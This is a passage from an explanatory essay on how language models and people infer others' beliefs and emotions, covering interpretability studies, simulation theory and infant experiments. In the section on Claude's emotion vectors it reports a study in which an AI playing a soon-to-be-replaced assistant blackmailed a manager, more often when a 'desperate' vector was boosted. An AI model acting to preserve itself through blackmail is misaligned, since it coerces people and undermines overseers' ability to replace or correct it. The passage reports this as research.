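| What the person will do | 0.48 |
| What the person believes | 0.78 |
| What the person wants | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and wants together | 0.39 |

Part of the mismatch may be reasonable. Waiting another 85 minutes could easily bother someone more than walking 50 steps, so even a good causal model might predict different choices in the two worlds. But that difference doesn't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.18 for wants.

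The final experiment stayed within one world at a time. Bayes' rule connects predicting an action with inferring the belief behind it:

**P(belief | action, desires) ∝ P(action | belief, desires) × P(belief)**

GPT-4o's predictions supply the first term on the right, so the researchers could calculate what it should infer from an action and compare this with its answer when asked directly. Suppose Jason dislikes oranges. A model gives him a 90% chance of walking to the basket if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and a 5% chance if he thinks it holds apples or both fruits. If the three beliefs are equally likely beforehand and he walks to the basket, the probability that he thought the box held only oranges is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 90%. A model that answers 40% when asked directly isn't using the same knowledge to infer beliefs as it uses to predict actions.

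Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient test, which many different combinations of beliefs and desires could pass. They fed the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o had inferred back into the prediction question and checked whether it predicted the action it had explained. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect consistency they were looking for on both tests, in both worlds.

These consistency tests don't depend on human answers, so a system with a strange but consistent theory of people would pass. This makes them a more direct check for a causal model than agreement with a majority. But Muchovej and colleagues didn't report how consistent people are on the same questions, and near-perfect consistency may be too high a standard. They also tested only one model, in November 2024. They expected other models of the time to perform similarly and left open whether later ones would.

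### Recognising a belief without using it

Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed yoghurt that has gone mouldy inside. She doesn't know about the mould, so she will probably pay for it. SimpleToM is a set of short stories like this, with questions about what the person knows, what they will do next and whether their behaviour was reasonable. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave these questions to three small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about the person's mental state but only 28.9% of those about what the person would do.

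Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. Llama's score of 28.9% means it usually predicted what someone who knew about the mould would do. A child would make the same mistake by saying that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, then predicting that she would look in the box. In terms of the causal diagram, the model had the right value for the belief, but its prediction didn't depend on it. This error isn't visible in Llama's average over all the questions, which was 51.5%, close to chance.

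A prompt that reminded Llama of the person's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Also training it briefly on an answered question from a related story raised the score to 69.7%. Llama therefore failed at least partly because it didn't use information it could work out. Saxena and colleagues caution that improvement with help doesn't show that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. A phrase like "she doesn't know" next to the question might simply make the ordinary answer more likely.

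The effects of other kinds of help also suggest that the answers did not come from a single causal model. When Llama's prompt included an answered question, its score for predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score for judging whether behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both answers depend on what the person knew, so if the example had improved how Llama used beliefs, both scores should have risen.

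The gap was much smaller or absent on other tests. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the three models scored at most 8.5 points lower on applying mental states than on recognising them, and one scored slightly higher. The models had a different problem on DynToM, in which people's mental states change from scene to scene. They couldn't reliably work out how one state led to another, even with a table of everyone's mental states in the prompt. With the table, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5% on questions with seven or eight options.

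These models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in larger ones. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) also reports a mismatch between what models represent internally and how they behave. Adjusting the layers that carry information about mental states improved social reasoning and dialogue, which supports the idea that models sometimes fail to use information they already represent.

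### Adapting to an opponent

Predicting what somebody will do is also different from adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "functional" theory of mind for the ability to adapt. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues tested this ability with two games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). In the inspection game, the model played an employee who decided in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect.

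GPT-5, released in August 2025, earned 26.6 points per round, about as many as the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but 27.8 when the prompt made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so some of the improvement may have come from something other than good predictions. Groups that changed their moves more often also tended to earn more, perhaps because they were harder to anticipate.

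The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. Sohail and colleagues replaced the usual names with the letters J, Q and Z because models have biases in the familiar version. GPT-5 adjusted its number of "he thinks that I think" steps to suit the opponent and did better than the human players. This result is a good reason not to assume that the failures of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B apply to language models in general.

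To estimate the depth of reasoning, the researchers compared each player's choices with several mathematical models. One assumes that the player learns only which moves have been rewarded. Another assumes that the player tracks the opponent's habits, and a third that the player also allows for how the opponent will react to the player's own moves. The third model fitted people's choices best in the inspection game. However, a network could produce the same pattern of choices in another way, which is again a problem of identifiability. The beliefs involved are also simple, since they concern an opponent's next move in a game with known payoffs.

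### How a network keeps track of who believes what

A language model may have memorised the answers to well-known tests such as the Sally task. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski in which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks to rule this out. But even on new tasks, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out.

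A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that a series of layers revises. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the tokens' numbers and copies information from earlier tokens to later ones when their numbers match in a particular way.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model that uses 8,192 numbers per token. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when the question is about Bob's belief. Llama answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, and the researchers analysed only the ones it got right.

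They found that the network answers the question about Carla in roughly these steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an order number. Bob, the bottle and beer are number one of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are number two.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the order numbers of Carla and the cup next to coffee's own. This ties the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their order numbers to the last token, where the answer has to appear.
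4. Attention matches these copies with the ones stored at "coffee" and brings back the drink's order number, two.
5. Attention then uses that order number to find the drink itself, and the network produces the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The network processes the story before the question, so it has no information yet about which facts the answer will require. It stores the facts with labels, which lets it retrieve the right one later.

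The evidence comes from copying the last token's numbers from a second run into the original one. In the second run, Carla came before Bob and the drinks were different, so the correct answer was "tea". When the researchers copied the numbers after layer 56, the original run's answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", which wasn't the answer in either run. This makes sense if the copied numbers stood for "drink number one", since the first drink in the original story was beer.

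Some stories also stated whether one character could see the other. The network marks that sentence with a tag for who sees whom, and later tokens use the tag to fetch information about the person being watched. If Bob can't see Carla, the answer about his belief is "unknown", but the network named the drink when Prakash and colleagues copied in its internal numbers from a story in which he can see her. They couldn't establish exactly what information this lookback fetches, though they suspect it is the watched character's order number.

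These swaps are interventions on the network, in the sense of do(x). They show what inside the network causes its answer, which questioning the model alone can't show. Finding those causes doesn't by itself show that the network has a causal model of minds. The experiments found one link of such a model, from what someone does or sees to what they believe. The stories contain no desires, emotions or actions to predict, and the instructions told the model to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. Parts of the analysis also held for the larger Llama-3.1-405B and for another set of stories.

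### Parts that several social tasks share

A causal model of minds should be useful for more than one task. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared theory of mind with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 open models, those that did better at one tended to do better at the other (correlation 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did.

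Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible in 20 of the models, from the Qwen-2.5, Llama, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2 families. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer, and the question is where Tom will look. In a comparison story, a bus now leaves an hour later than its printed schedule shows, and the question is what time is printed. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a person's belief. The researchers identified the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1% of all units in the network, and set them to zero.

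Scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics fell when the researchers switched off the selected units. They fell slightly more than when the researchers switched off the same number of units that didn't distinguish between the stories. On the statistical scale they used, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than with the comparison units. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from losing units of either kind. Tsvilodub and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the effect on pragmatics was larger than the effect on general language ability, and they describe their evidence as suggestive.

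Switching off the selected units did similar harm to entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. The lookbacks in Llama also do this kind of tracking. The common element in social tasks may be this tracking, which stories about objects also require, rather than anything specific to minds.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar dependence during training. They tested Olmo2 and Pythia, two families of open models, at successive stages. The models generally learned to answer questions about the situation before they could pass the false-belief task. Even so, Olmo2 13B did not fully separate the characters' knowledge. Its answers about what one character knew also depended on what the other character knew, although the first character always knew where the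 object was.

### Changing an appraisal inside a model

The internal studies above leave out why people feel as they do. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing this. It uses 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. The people who lived through the events chose their own emotion from a list of 13 and rated 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was and who was responsible for it. Unlike most emotion-recognition datasets, this one therefore records what people said they had felt.

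Tak and colleagues tested ten small open models and kept the events for which a model's answer matched the writer's. They trained probes, which are simple formulas for reading an emotion from a network's internal numbers. The probes worked best from about the middle layers onwards. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also copied numbers from these layers between runs. This often transferred the emotion from one story to the other, which shows that the network uses those numbers.

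They then looked for appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. For each appraisal, they found the direction in which the network's numbers move as people's ratings go up, and removed whatever it shared with the directions for other appraisals. Adding the result to the network's numbers while it reads a story turns the appraisal up or down:

**x → x + β · z / ‖z‖**

Here x is the network's list of numbers, z is the direction for the appraisal, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. β sets the size of the change, and a negative β reduces the appraisal.

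When Tak and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of "someone else was responsible", it output "anger" more often, and when they weakened it, the model output "guilt" more often. Increasing pleasantness led to more answers of joy and pride, while reducing it led to more of sadness, guilt and anger. Appraisal theory predicts these changes, and responsibility is the appraisal that distinguishes the betrayed woman from the gambler. The interventions worked in layer 9 of 16. In earlier layers the results made little psychological sense, and in later ones there was almost no effect.

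This comes close to testing whether the network derives emotions from appraisals, but it doesn't settle the question. People who blame somebody else are often angry, so the direction for blame may partly be a direction for anger, and adding it may produce the word "anger" directly. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals in the network may only be correlated with emotions, or may result from them. Researchers could learn more by asking the model other questions after adding the direction. If it also named a different culprit and suggested different ways to help, it would be treating blame as a cause with several effects. If only the emotion word changed, a shortcut from the direction to the word would be more likely.

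### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of this kind, examined a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the leading models at the time. Anthropic's researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the network's internal numbers over the stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text. The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the network's numbers that goes with that emotion.

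These vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one prompt, a user says they feel great because they have taken Tylenol and the pain is gone. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, raised the activity of the "terrified" vector in the later layers. Only one digit changed, so the network must have combined the dose with what it had learned about the drug. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* also used texts without any emotion words in its experiments to avoid relying on surface cues.

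The user in the Tylenol example feels fine, which raises the question of whose emotion the vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity as an assessment of the situation. They found that the vectors usually track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, and don't continuously record how one person feels. When a text introduces two people with different emotions and later mentions one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again. The network also uses separate directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other person in a conversation, and these work the same way for users, Claude and invented characters.

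Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe on conversations in which characters showed, hid or simply didn't mention their emotions. It identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with no clear emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations. This method didn't find a lasting record of a person's feelings in Claude, though one may exist.

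The vectors also affect what Claude does. In one test, Claude plays a company's AI system that is about to be replaced and discovers that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, while doing the opposite lowered it to zero. The researchers had derived the vectors from stories about other people, so their effect on Claude's own behaviour is good evidence that the network links emotions to the actions they tend to cause.

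Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply any feeling. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this term goes too far. In their view, an emotion has to involve interpreting a situation flexibly and then reorganising how the whole system works. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude picks up the emotional significance of a situation, but they see no evidence of this wider reorganisation. They also point out that studies of the human brain haven't found one consistent pattern for each emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like fear itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly interprets the results as evidence of emotion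 concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

This criticism bears more on whether Claude has emotions than on whether it can model other people's. To work out why someone is afraid, a system needs a usable concept of fear, linked to its causes and effects, but it doesn't obviously need its own attention to narrow. In the experiments, changing a dose changed the vector's activity, and changing the vector changed behaviour, which is evidence for some of these links. But the researchers didn't test whether one vector carries the effect from a person's beliefs, through their emotion, to their actions.

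*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises another possibility, that the vectors track kinds of situation instead of emotions. The "desperate" vector might stand for having little time and few options, and the "terrified" vector for danger. That would also explain why "terrified" became active for a user who felt great. Bommana and colleagues' scene with the mother and daughter at the jammed door could help test this, since the two characters are in the same situation. If the vectors represent what each person feels, "afraid" should be active when the story turns to the mother, and "relieved" when it turns to her daughter.

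## The argument that one must have felt an emotion to understand it

Language models learned most of what they know about fear from people's descriptions of it. A person who reads about a mother at a jammed door can also imagine being in her place and find the thought frightening. Simulation theorists think this is how people usually understand each other. If they are right, a system that can't be afraid may lack the main way people work out why someone else is afraid.

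### Running one's own mind on another person's situation

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described simulation as a procedure with three stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Suppose a colleague is trying to understand the woman whose friend betrayed her:

1. He imagines believing what she believes and wanting what she wants. His own emotional processes react to these pretend beliefs and desires, and produce an imitation of hurt.
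2. He notices this state in himself and classifies it as hurt.
3. He judges that the woman is hurt.

The processes run "off-line", so he doesn't confront the friend himself. He also has to keep his own beliefs and preferences out of the simulation, which Goldman calls "quarantining".

The colleague doesn't need a theory of how hurt arises. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare this with predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model plane and test it. People who simulate each other don't have to build a model, because they can use their own minds.

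Imagining oneself in another person's place is especially useful for exceptions. "Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar" is a reasonable rule, but it fails if he realises that his little sister dropped the dollar and is crying about it. A theory would need further rules for this case and countless others. Someone who imagines being Jimmy may notice the problem without such a rule.

Simulation can also answer the questions that a causal model answers. The colleague can intervene on one of the pretend inputs, for example by imagining that the betrayal was an accident, and run the process again to see whether he still feels hurt. He may be unable to list the variables involved, but his own mind contains the causes and effects. So even if simulation theory is right, people could be using a causal model of other minds, though they would have been born with much of it instead of learning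 it.

Imagination runs from causes to effects, though, and explaining someone's behaviour means going the other way. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, suggests that people try out possible explanations on their own planning system until one produces the behaviour they saw. This is inverse planning with a different source for one of the terms:

**P(reason | action) ∝ P_own(action | reason) × P(reason)**

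P_own is how likely the observer would be to act that way herself. Suppose a guest leaves a party early. The observer imagines that she would leave 80% of the time if she were upset and 20% of the time if she were tired. If both reasons are equally likely beforehand, she would be 80% sure that he is upset. But if this guest leaves 80% of the time whether he is upset or tired, the right answer is 50%.

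Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who developed inverse planning, took the middle term to come from a theory of how people plan. Gordon points out that they accepted that a simulation account would fit their data just as well. The model of Split or Steal has the same problem. Its success suggests that people infer motives from choices, but it doesn't show whether they do this by consulting a theory or their own reactions.

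Gordon extends the idea to emotions. When someone looks frightened, people look around for the cause, using their own emotional responses to find it. If a rival for an award looks elated in front of a list of winners, an observer sees at once that the rival's name must be on it, although the observer would be pleased to find his own name there, not the rival's.

Gordon disagrees with Goldman about the second stage. He thinks people rarely inspect their own states and then transfer them to others. Instead, they assume by default that whatever they take to be a fact is a fact for everyone, and make corrections only when somebody behaves unexpectedly. He compares this to video compression, which stores only what changes from one frame to the next. If a man looking at his phone walks straight into a deep puddle, an observer explains it by removing the puddle from the facts available to the man.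 Goldman's version would require a machine to have an inner state that it could notice and classify, while Gordon's would require only processes that respond to the world much as people's do.

### How similar the two minds have to be

Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person needs theory to simulate a bridge because the two are so unlike, whereas two people are alike enough that one can run the same process as the other. This works as long as they are alike, even if the simulator doesn't know that they are.

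The reply is a good one for people, but it leaves a system without human emotional processes in the position of Dennett imagining the bridge. It could predict what people feel, but only from knowledge about them. Whether current language models are in that position depends partly on what Claude's emotion vectors turn out to be.

Simulation theory does not imply that an observer must have felt an emotion before to understand it. The colleague needs emotional processes that would react to a betrayal as the woman's did, but he can apply them to an imagined betrayal even if he has never been betrayed. The theory therefore supports the claim that the observer needs a certain kind of mind. The claim that the observer must have lived through the same thing needs another argument.

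### What one's own case supplies

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of that argument in the nineteenth century, when he proposed that people infer other minds by analogy with their own. A woman who has been betrayed knows what happened to her, what she felt and what she did next. With anyone else, she can observe only what happened and what they did, not the feeling that connects the two.

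This could solve a problem that observation can't. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour π fits any set of wants R, given a suitable planner p that turns wants into actions. A host who has a planner of her own can require instead that

**p_own(R) = π**

In other words, the guest's wants must be ones that would have led *her*, with his beliefs, to refuse the cake and then accept it on hearing that it was fresh. This rules out the explanation that he always does the opposite of what would get him what he wants. He might still have wanted to refuse once and then accept, so she also has to assume that he wants the sorts of things she does. She can get both assumptions from herself instead of learning them from his behaviour.

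That is the best reason to think experience provides something data can't, but it has weaknesses. The host has only one example to generalise from, and she can't tell from her own experience that her guest resembles her. She may also know herself less well than the argument assumes. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, recalls that the psychologist Daryl Bem found in the late 1960s that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions. Bem concluded that people explain all behaviour, including their own, with a causal theory.

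Having a mental state also isn't enough to understand it in others. Two-year-olds can reason accurately about someone who wants something different from what they want, but they take at least another year to understand that someone can believe something different. Saxe points out that they have had both beliefs and desires of their own all along. If children learned to understand others from their own experience, it is hard to see why they would understand beliefs so much later than desires.

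These assumptions also need not come from the host's own case. Evolution may have built them into people before they had any experience, and a machine might get them from its developers or from text.

### What a feeling is like and what brings it about

Several philosophers have argued that some knowledge comes only from having an experience. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974 that people can learn how a bat's echolocation works without finding out what it is like for the bat. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something new. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a woman deciding whether to have a first child can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't weigh the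 decision in the usual way.

Even if all three are right, Mary knows before she leaves the room which light makes people say "red" and what happens in their brains when they see it. Jackson's thought experiment requires her to have the complete causal account and lack only the experience. A Mary who had never been afraid could likewise know that burglars frighten people, and that a frightened person will check the locks and calm down on learning that the noise was the cat. Her first fright might teach her what fear is like, but she would already know what causes fear and how frightened people behave.

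Unlike Mary, real people don't know every fact about fear, and being afraid may be a quick and easy way to learn many of them. Experience is then a convenient source of causal knowledge, but a machine with enough other sources might not need it.

Many causes of behaviour also have no feeling attached to them. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009) gives an example from the psychologist Ian Apperly. A man stops at his gym early on a Monday, finds it closed and drives on to work, having forgotten that it is a national holiday. His forgetting explains why he went to the gym, but forgetting doesn't feel like anything, so even a perfect memory of what he experienced that morning wouldn't contain the explanation.

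How an emotion feels can itself cause behavior. Someone who has had a panic attack may avoid crowded trains because the attack was so unpleasant, and an observer who thinks of it as mild nervousness will underestimate how far she will go to avoid another. Knowing what panic is like would help him, but to predict her behavior he needs to know how bad the attack was for her, which he can learn by asking her or by seeing how many crowded trains she lets pass.

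Sometimes the experience also matters to the other person. A bereaved man may take comfort from a widow who says she knows how he feels, because she has been through it. A machine could predict that her words would comfort him, but it couldn't truthfully say them itself.

### Errors that a simulation shouldn't make

Saxe argues that people's mistakes about each other are not the kind that simulation would produce. She starts with the example of a rubber ring that shoots off the end of a spiral waterslide. Many people draw its path to the pool as a curve that continues the bend of the slide. Someone using a scale model of the slide would also make mistakes, but they would be spread evenly around the right answer. When almost everybody errs in the same direction, they are probably using a theory that is slightly wrong.

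Saxe's clearest case comes from an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A four-year-old and an adult sit in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow ones. A bead from the red-and-green dish is put into a bag, hidden from view, and only the child knows that it is green. The experimenter then asks the child what colour the adult thinks it is. The right answer is that the adult doesn't know, or thinks it is red or green. Most children say the adult thinks it is red, and none say yellow. Saxe concludes that the children follow a simple rule, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

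Adults make systematic errors as well. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake, and 26 of 40 continued to the strongest. Fourteen Yale students who read a detailed description beforehand predicted that at most 3 people in 100 would do so. Adults can also be too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often each was responsible for good and bad events in the marriage. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad.

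The usual defence is that a simulation with faulty inputs will produce faulty outputs. On Goldman's account, quarantining one's own beliefs takes effort, and when it fails they leak into the simulation. This explains why people tend to assume that others know what they know, and Saxe accepts the explanation for that error. But it doesn't explain the child's answer in the bead experiment. She should have said "green" if her own knowledge had leaked in, or that the adult didn't know if she had kept it out.

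In *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, Short and Riggs (2016) suggest why the child answers "red". To simulate the adult, the child has to suppress the fact that the bead is green. If she can't yet limit this suppression to the simulation, she also suppresses "green" as a possible answer, which leaves only "red". This is plausible, and it implies that the error should disappear as children get better at controlling what they suppress. The bead result alone doesn't distinguish this account from Saxe's rule, since both lead to the same answer.

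Short and Riggs argue that adult observers are too calm to simulate the situation accurately. The Yale students weren't facing a man in a white coat who insisted that they continue, so their simulations left out the pressure to conform. A study from 1975 gives this some support. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores meant nothing, participants still tended to believe they were good or bad at the task. When Stich and Nichols described the study to students and asked what would happen, most got it wrong. But observers who had watched a whole session through a one-way mirror also went on believing in the participants' scores. Being close to the situation seems to have produced the same bias in them.

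This defence may save simulation theory, but it weakens the argument for lived experience. The Yale students had surely obeyed teachers and other authorities against their better judgement, yet that experience didn't help them predict what Milgram's participants would do. On Short and Riggs's account, they would have had to feel the pressure while making the prediction. But anyone who has read Milgram's results can predict, without feeling anything, roughly what a similar group would do.

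The defence is least convincing for the married couples. Short and Riggs suggest that people remember their own actions more easily than their partner's, and so claim too much responsibility for good and bad events alike. They think observers fail to simulate this bias. But an observer who leaves it out should expect fair claims, and people expected selfish ones. Kruger and Gilovich also asked students to predict the couples' answers and explain their predictions. For at least one of the activities, 83% of the students gave the explanation that people would want to look good, which sounds like a theory. Short and Riggs rightly warn that a judgement can fit a rule without coming from one, but here the students stated the rule themselves.

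Other errors are evidence for simulation. When researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT", those who agreed thought 60% of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused thought only 27% would agree. Short and Riggs point out that we would expect this from people who consult their own reactions.

### Accounts that use both

Since the errors are evidence for both theory and simulation, many researchers now think that people use both. It is harder to say what each is used for. Jane Heal limits simulation to thoughts that follow from one another in an intelligible way. If a man wants sushi and believes he can order it by phoning a certain restaurant, an observer can work out what he will do by imagining having the same want and belief. But if he has taken an unfamiliar drug, the observer needs to know what the drug does, because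 imagining having swallowed it won't help.

Emotions seem to fall on both sides of Heal's line. The woman's hurt at the betrayal makes sense given what she believed about her friend, so an observer can follow it by imagining her point of view. She may also be short-tempered because she hasn't slept, which is more like the effect of the drug. A full explanation of her emotions that afternoon could need both methods.

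The evidence that people use their own capacity for an emotion to recognise it in others is strongest for basic emotions seen in a face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2003 brain-scanning study in which the left anterior insula became active both when people smelled something foul and when they watched videos of disgusted faces. People with Huntington's disease, who have difficulty feeling disgust, also have difficulty recognising it in faces, but not from other visual evidence. Luca Barlassina therefore proposes a mixed account of disgust. Feeling disgust may matter more for recognising the emotion than for knowing what causes it.

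Beliefs are harder to explain by this sort of mirroring. Mirror neurons in monkeys fire both when the animal reaches for something and when it sees somebody else do so. Saxe suggested testing whether they would also fire when a person reaches for an apple that the monkey knows is gone but the person thinks is still there. In human brain scans, the areas that respond to stories about beliefs differ from those in the mirror system.

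Saxe also accepts that simulation may have a role, one that could matter more for a machine than for an adult. An infant may need to sense automatically that other people's bodies and movements resemble its own before it can start to build a theory of what they think. Experience would then help to build the causal model, even if an adult could later use the model without drawing on that experience.

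### A body with something at stake

Some writers think machines lack empathy because they have no life to lose. In *Processed Empathy*, a short position paper on AI companions, O'Driscoll and Dechant argue that empathy rests on autopoiesis, a living system's constant work to keep itself in existence. In their view, people care about each other because they know what it is to be fragile, while a program runs on hardware that doesn't care whether it survives, so its sympathetic words are predictions with no concern behind them. They compare this to a computer simulating a rainstorm in perfect detail without anything getting wet, an analogy they borrow from Erik Bekkers and Anna Ciaunica.

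A simulated rainstorm can still help people decide when to take an umbrella. O'Driscoll and Dechant grant that a program can register that someone is sad and predict the right comforting response. They claim that it doesn't feel the sadness or care about the person, which could be true even of a system that models the causes of sadness very well. They have practical reasons to insist on this difference, since they worry that lonely people will mistake a program's constant agreement for care and withdraw from human company.

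To concern understanding, the argument would have to show that vulnerability changes what a system can learn. One could argue that living things learn what matters because their mistakes harm them, and that a system never harmed by its mistakes will misjudge how much things matter. For example, it might know that people mind losing their savings and their friends but misjudge how much worse one loss is than the other. That worry is reasonable, but people's choices and complaints contain a good deal of evidence about how much they mind things, and O’Driscoll and Dechant offer no evidence that a system couldn't learn from it.

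### Understanding through interaction

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher thinks theory-theory and simulation theory both make the mistake of describing an onlooker who has to work out what is hidden in another person's mind. In *Simulation trouble* (2007) he argues that people are seldom aware of simulating anyone, and that an automatic brain process shouldn't count as simulation because it involves no pretending. He also doubts that copying someone's state could explain how people recognise feelings they don't share. If he projects his own reaction onto another person, Gallagher writes, "I understand only myself in that other's situation". Simulation theorists answer that people often do mistake their own reactions for someone else's.

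Gallagher's alternative, interaction theory, starts with infants. Long before they could have a theory, they exchange looks, sounds and gestures with the people who look after them. Towards the end of their first year, they begin to attend to objects together with other people and see how those people use them. On Gallagher's view, adults still understand each other mainly through this kind of interaction. They see a man's anger in how he slams the cupboard door, and respond without first inferring a hidden mental state.

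The relevant experience is having acted with other people and faced the results. A program that has only read about people has none of this experience, though a chatbot gets a limited form of it in conversation, where a wrong guess about someone's mood can bring a sharp reply. Direct perception also explains the case of the man at the cupboard better than that of the woman who smiles through her meeting, because she isn't showing what she feels. Even a visible emotion often leaves its cause unclear, since the man may be angry with his wife, his boss or someone else.

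Interaction theorists add that people also learn from stories. Nursery rhymes, plays, films and family anecdotes teach children what people do and why, which later helps them make sense of a stranger's behaviour. So the theory's account of how people understand *why* someone feels as they do relies on material that language models have in abundance. But the models lack an infant's practice with other people. On Gallagher's view, this practice comes before the stories and gives a child a basis for understanding the stories.

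## What people and animals understand of experiences they have not had

To test whether experience helps in understanding others, researchers have given infants and animals a new experience and checked whether it changed what they expected someone else to do. They have also studied people who lack a common experience, such as sight or pain, and people who have had the same experience as the person they are judging. If an experience is necessary for understanding someone else's state, nobody who lacks it should understand that state, and if it is sufficient, everybody who has it should. It may also be neither and only make understanding easier.

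### Infants who knew what a blindfold does

Infants of 10 to 12 months look where an adult turns if her eyes are open, but not if they are closed. Yet twelve-month-olds still look where she turns when she wears a blindfold, as if she could see through it. One possible reason is that they have often closed their own eyes but have little experience of blindfolds. Meltzoff and Brooks tested this explanation in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others* (2008) by giving infants experience with blindfolds.

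An experimenter played a game with 96 twelve-month-olds. With a third of them, she held an opaque black cloth in front of the infant's face for about a second whenever the infant looked at a toy. With another third, she did the same using a black cloth with a window cut out of it. The rest played with the cloth only while it lay flat on the table. She then put on an opaque blindfold and turned her head towards one of two objects, four times in all. Each time, infants scored 1 if they looked first at the object she was facing, −1 if they looked first at the other and 0 if they looked at neither, so their totals could range from −4 to 4.

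By 18 months, infants normally stop following the head turns of a blindfolded adult. In a second experiment, with 72 infants of this age, Meltzoff and Brooks therefore gave a third of them a trick cloth that looked opaque but was see-through when held close to the eyes.

| Age | Experience with the cloth | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | It blocked their view | 0.12 |
| 12 months | They could see through its window | 0.69 |
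| 12 months | It lay on the table | 0.56 |
| 18 months | It looked opaque but they could see through it | 1.04 |
| 18 months | It blocked their view | 0.12 |
| 18 months | It lay on the table | 0.33 |

At each age, the infants who had learned something new about the cloth treated the blindfolded adult differently than the other two groups did. The differences were small but statistically significant. The infants can't simply have matched one sight to another, because an infant behind the cloth sees darkness, while a blindfolded adult looks like a face with a black band across it.

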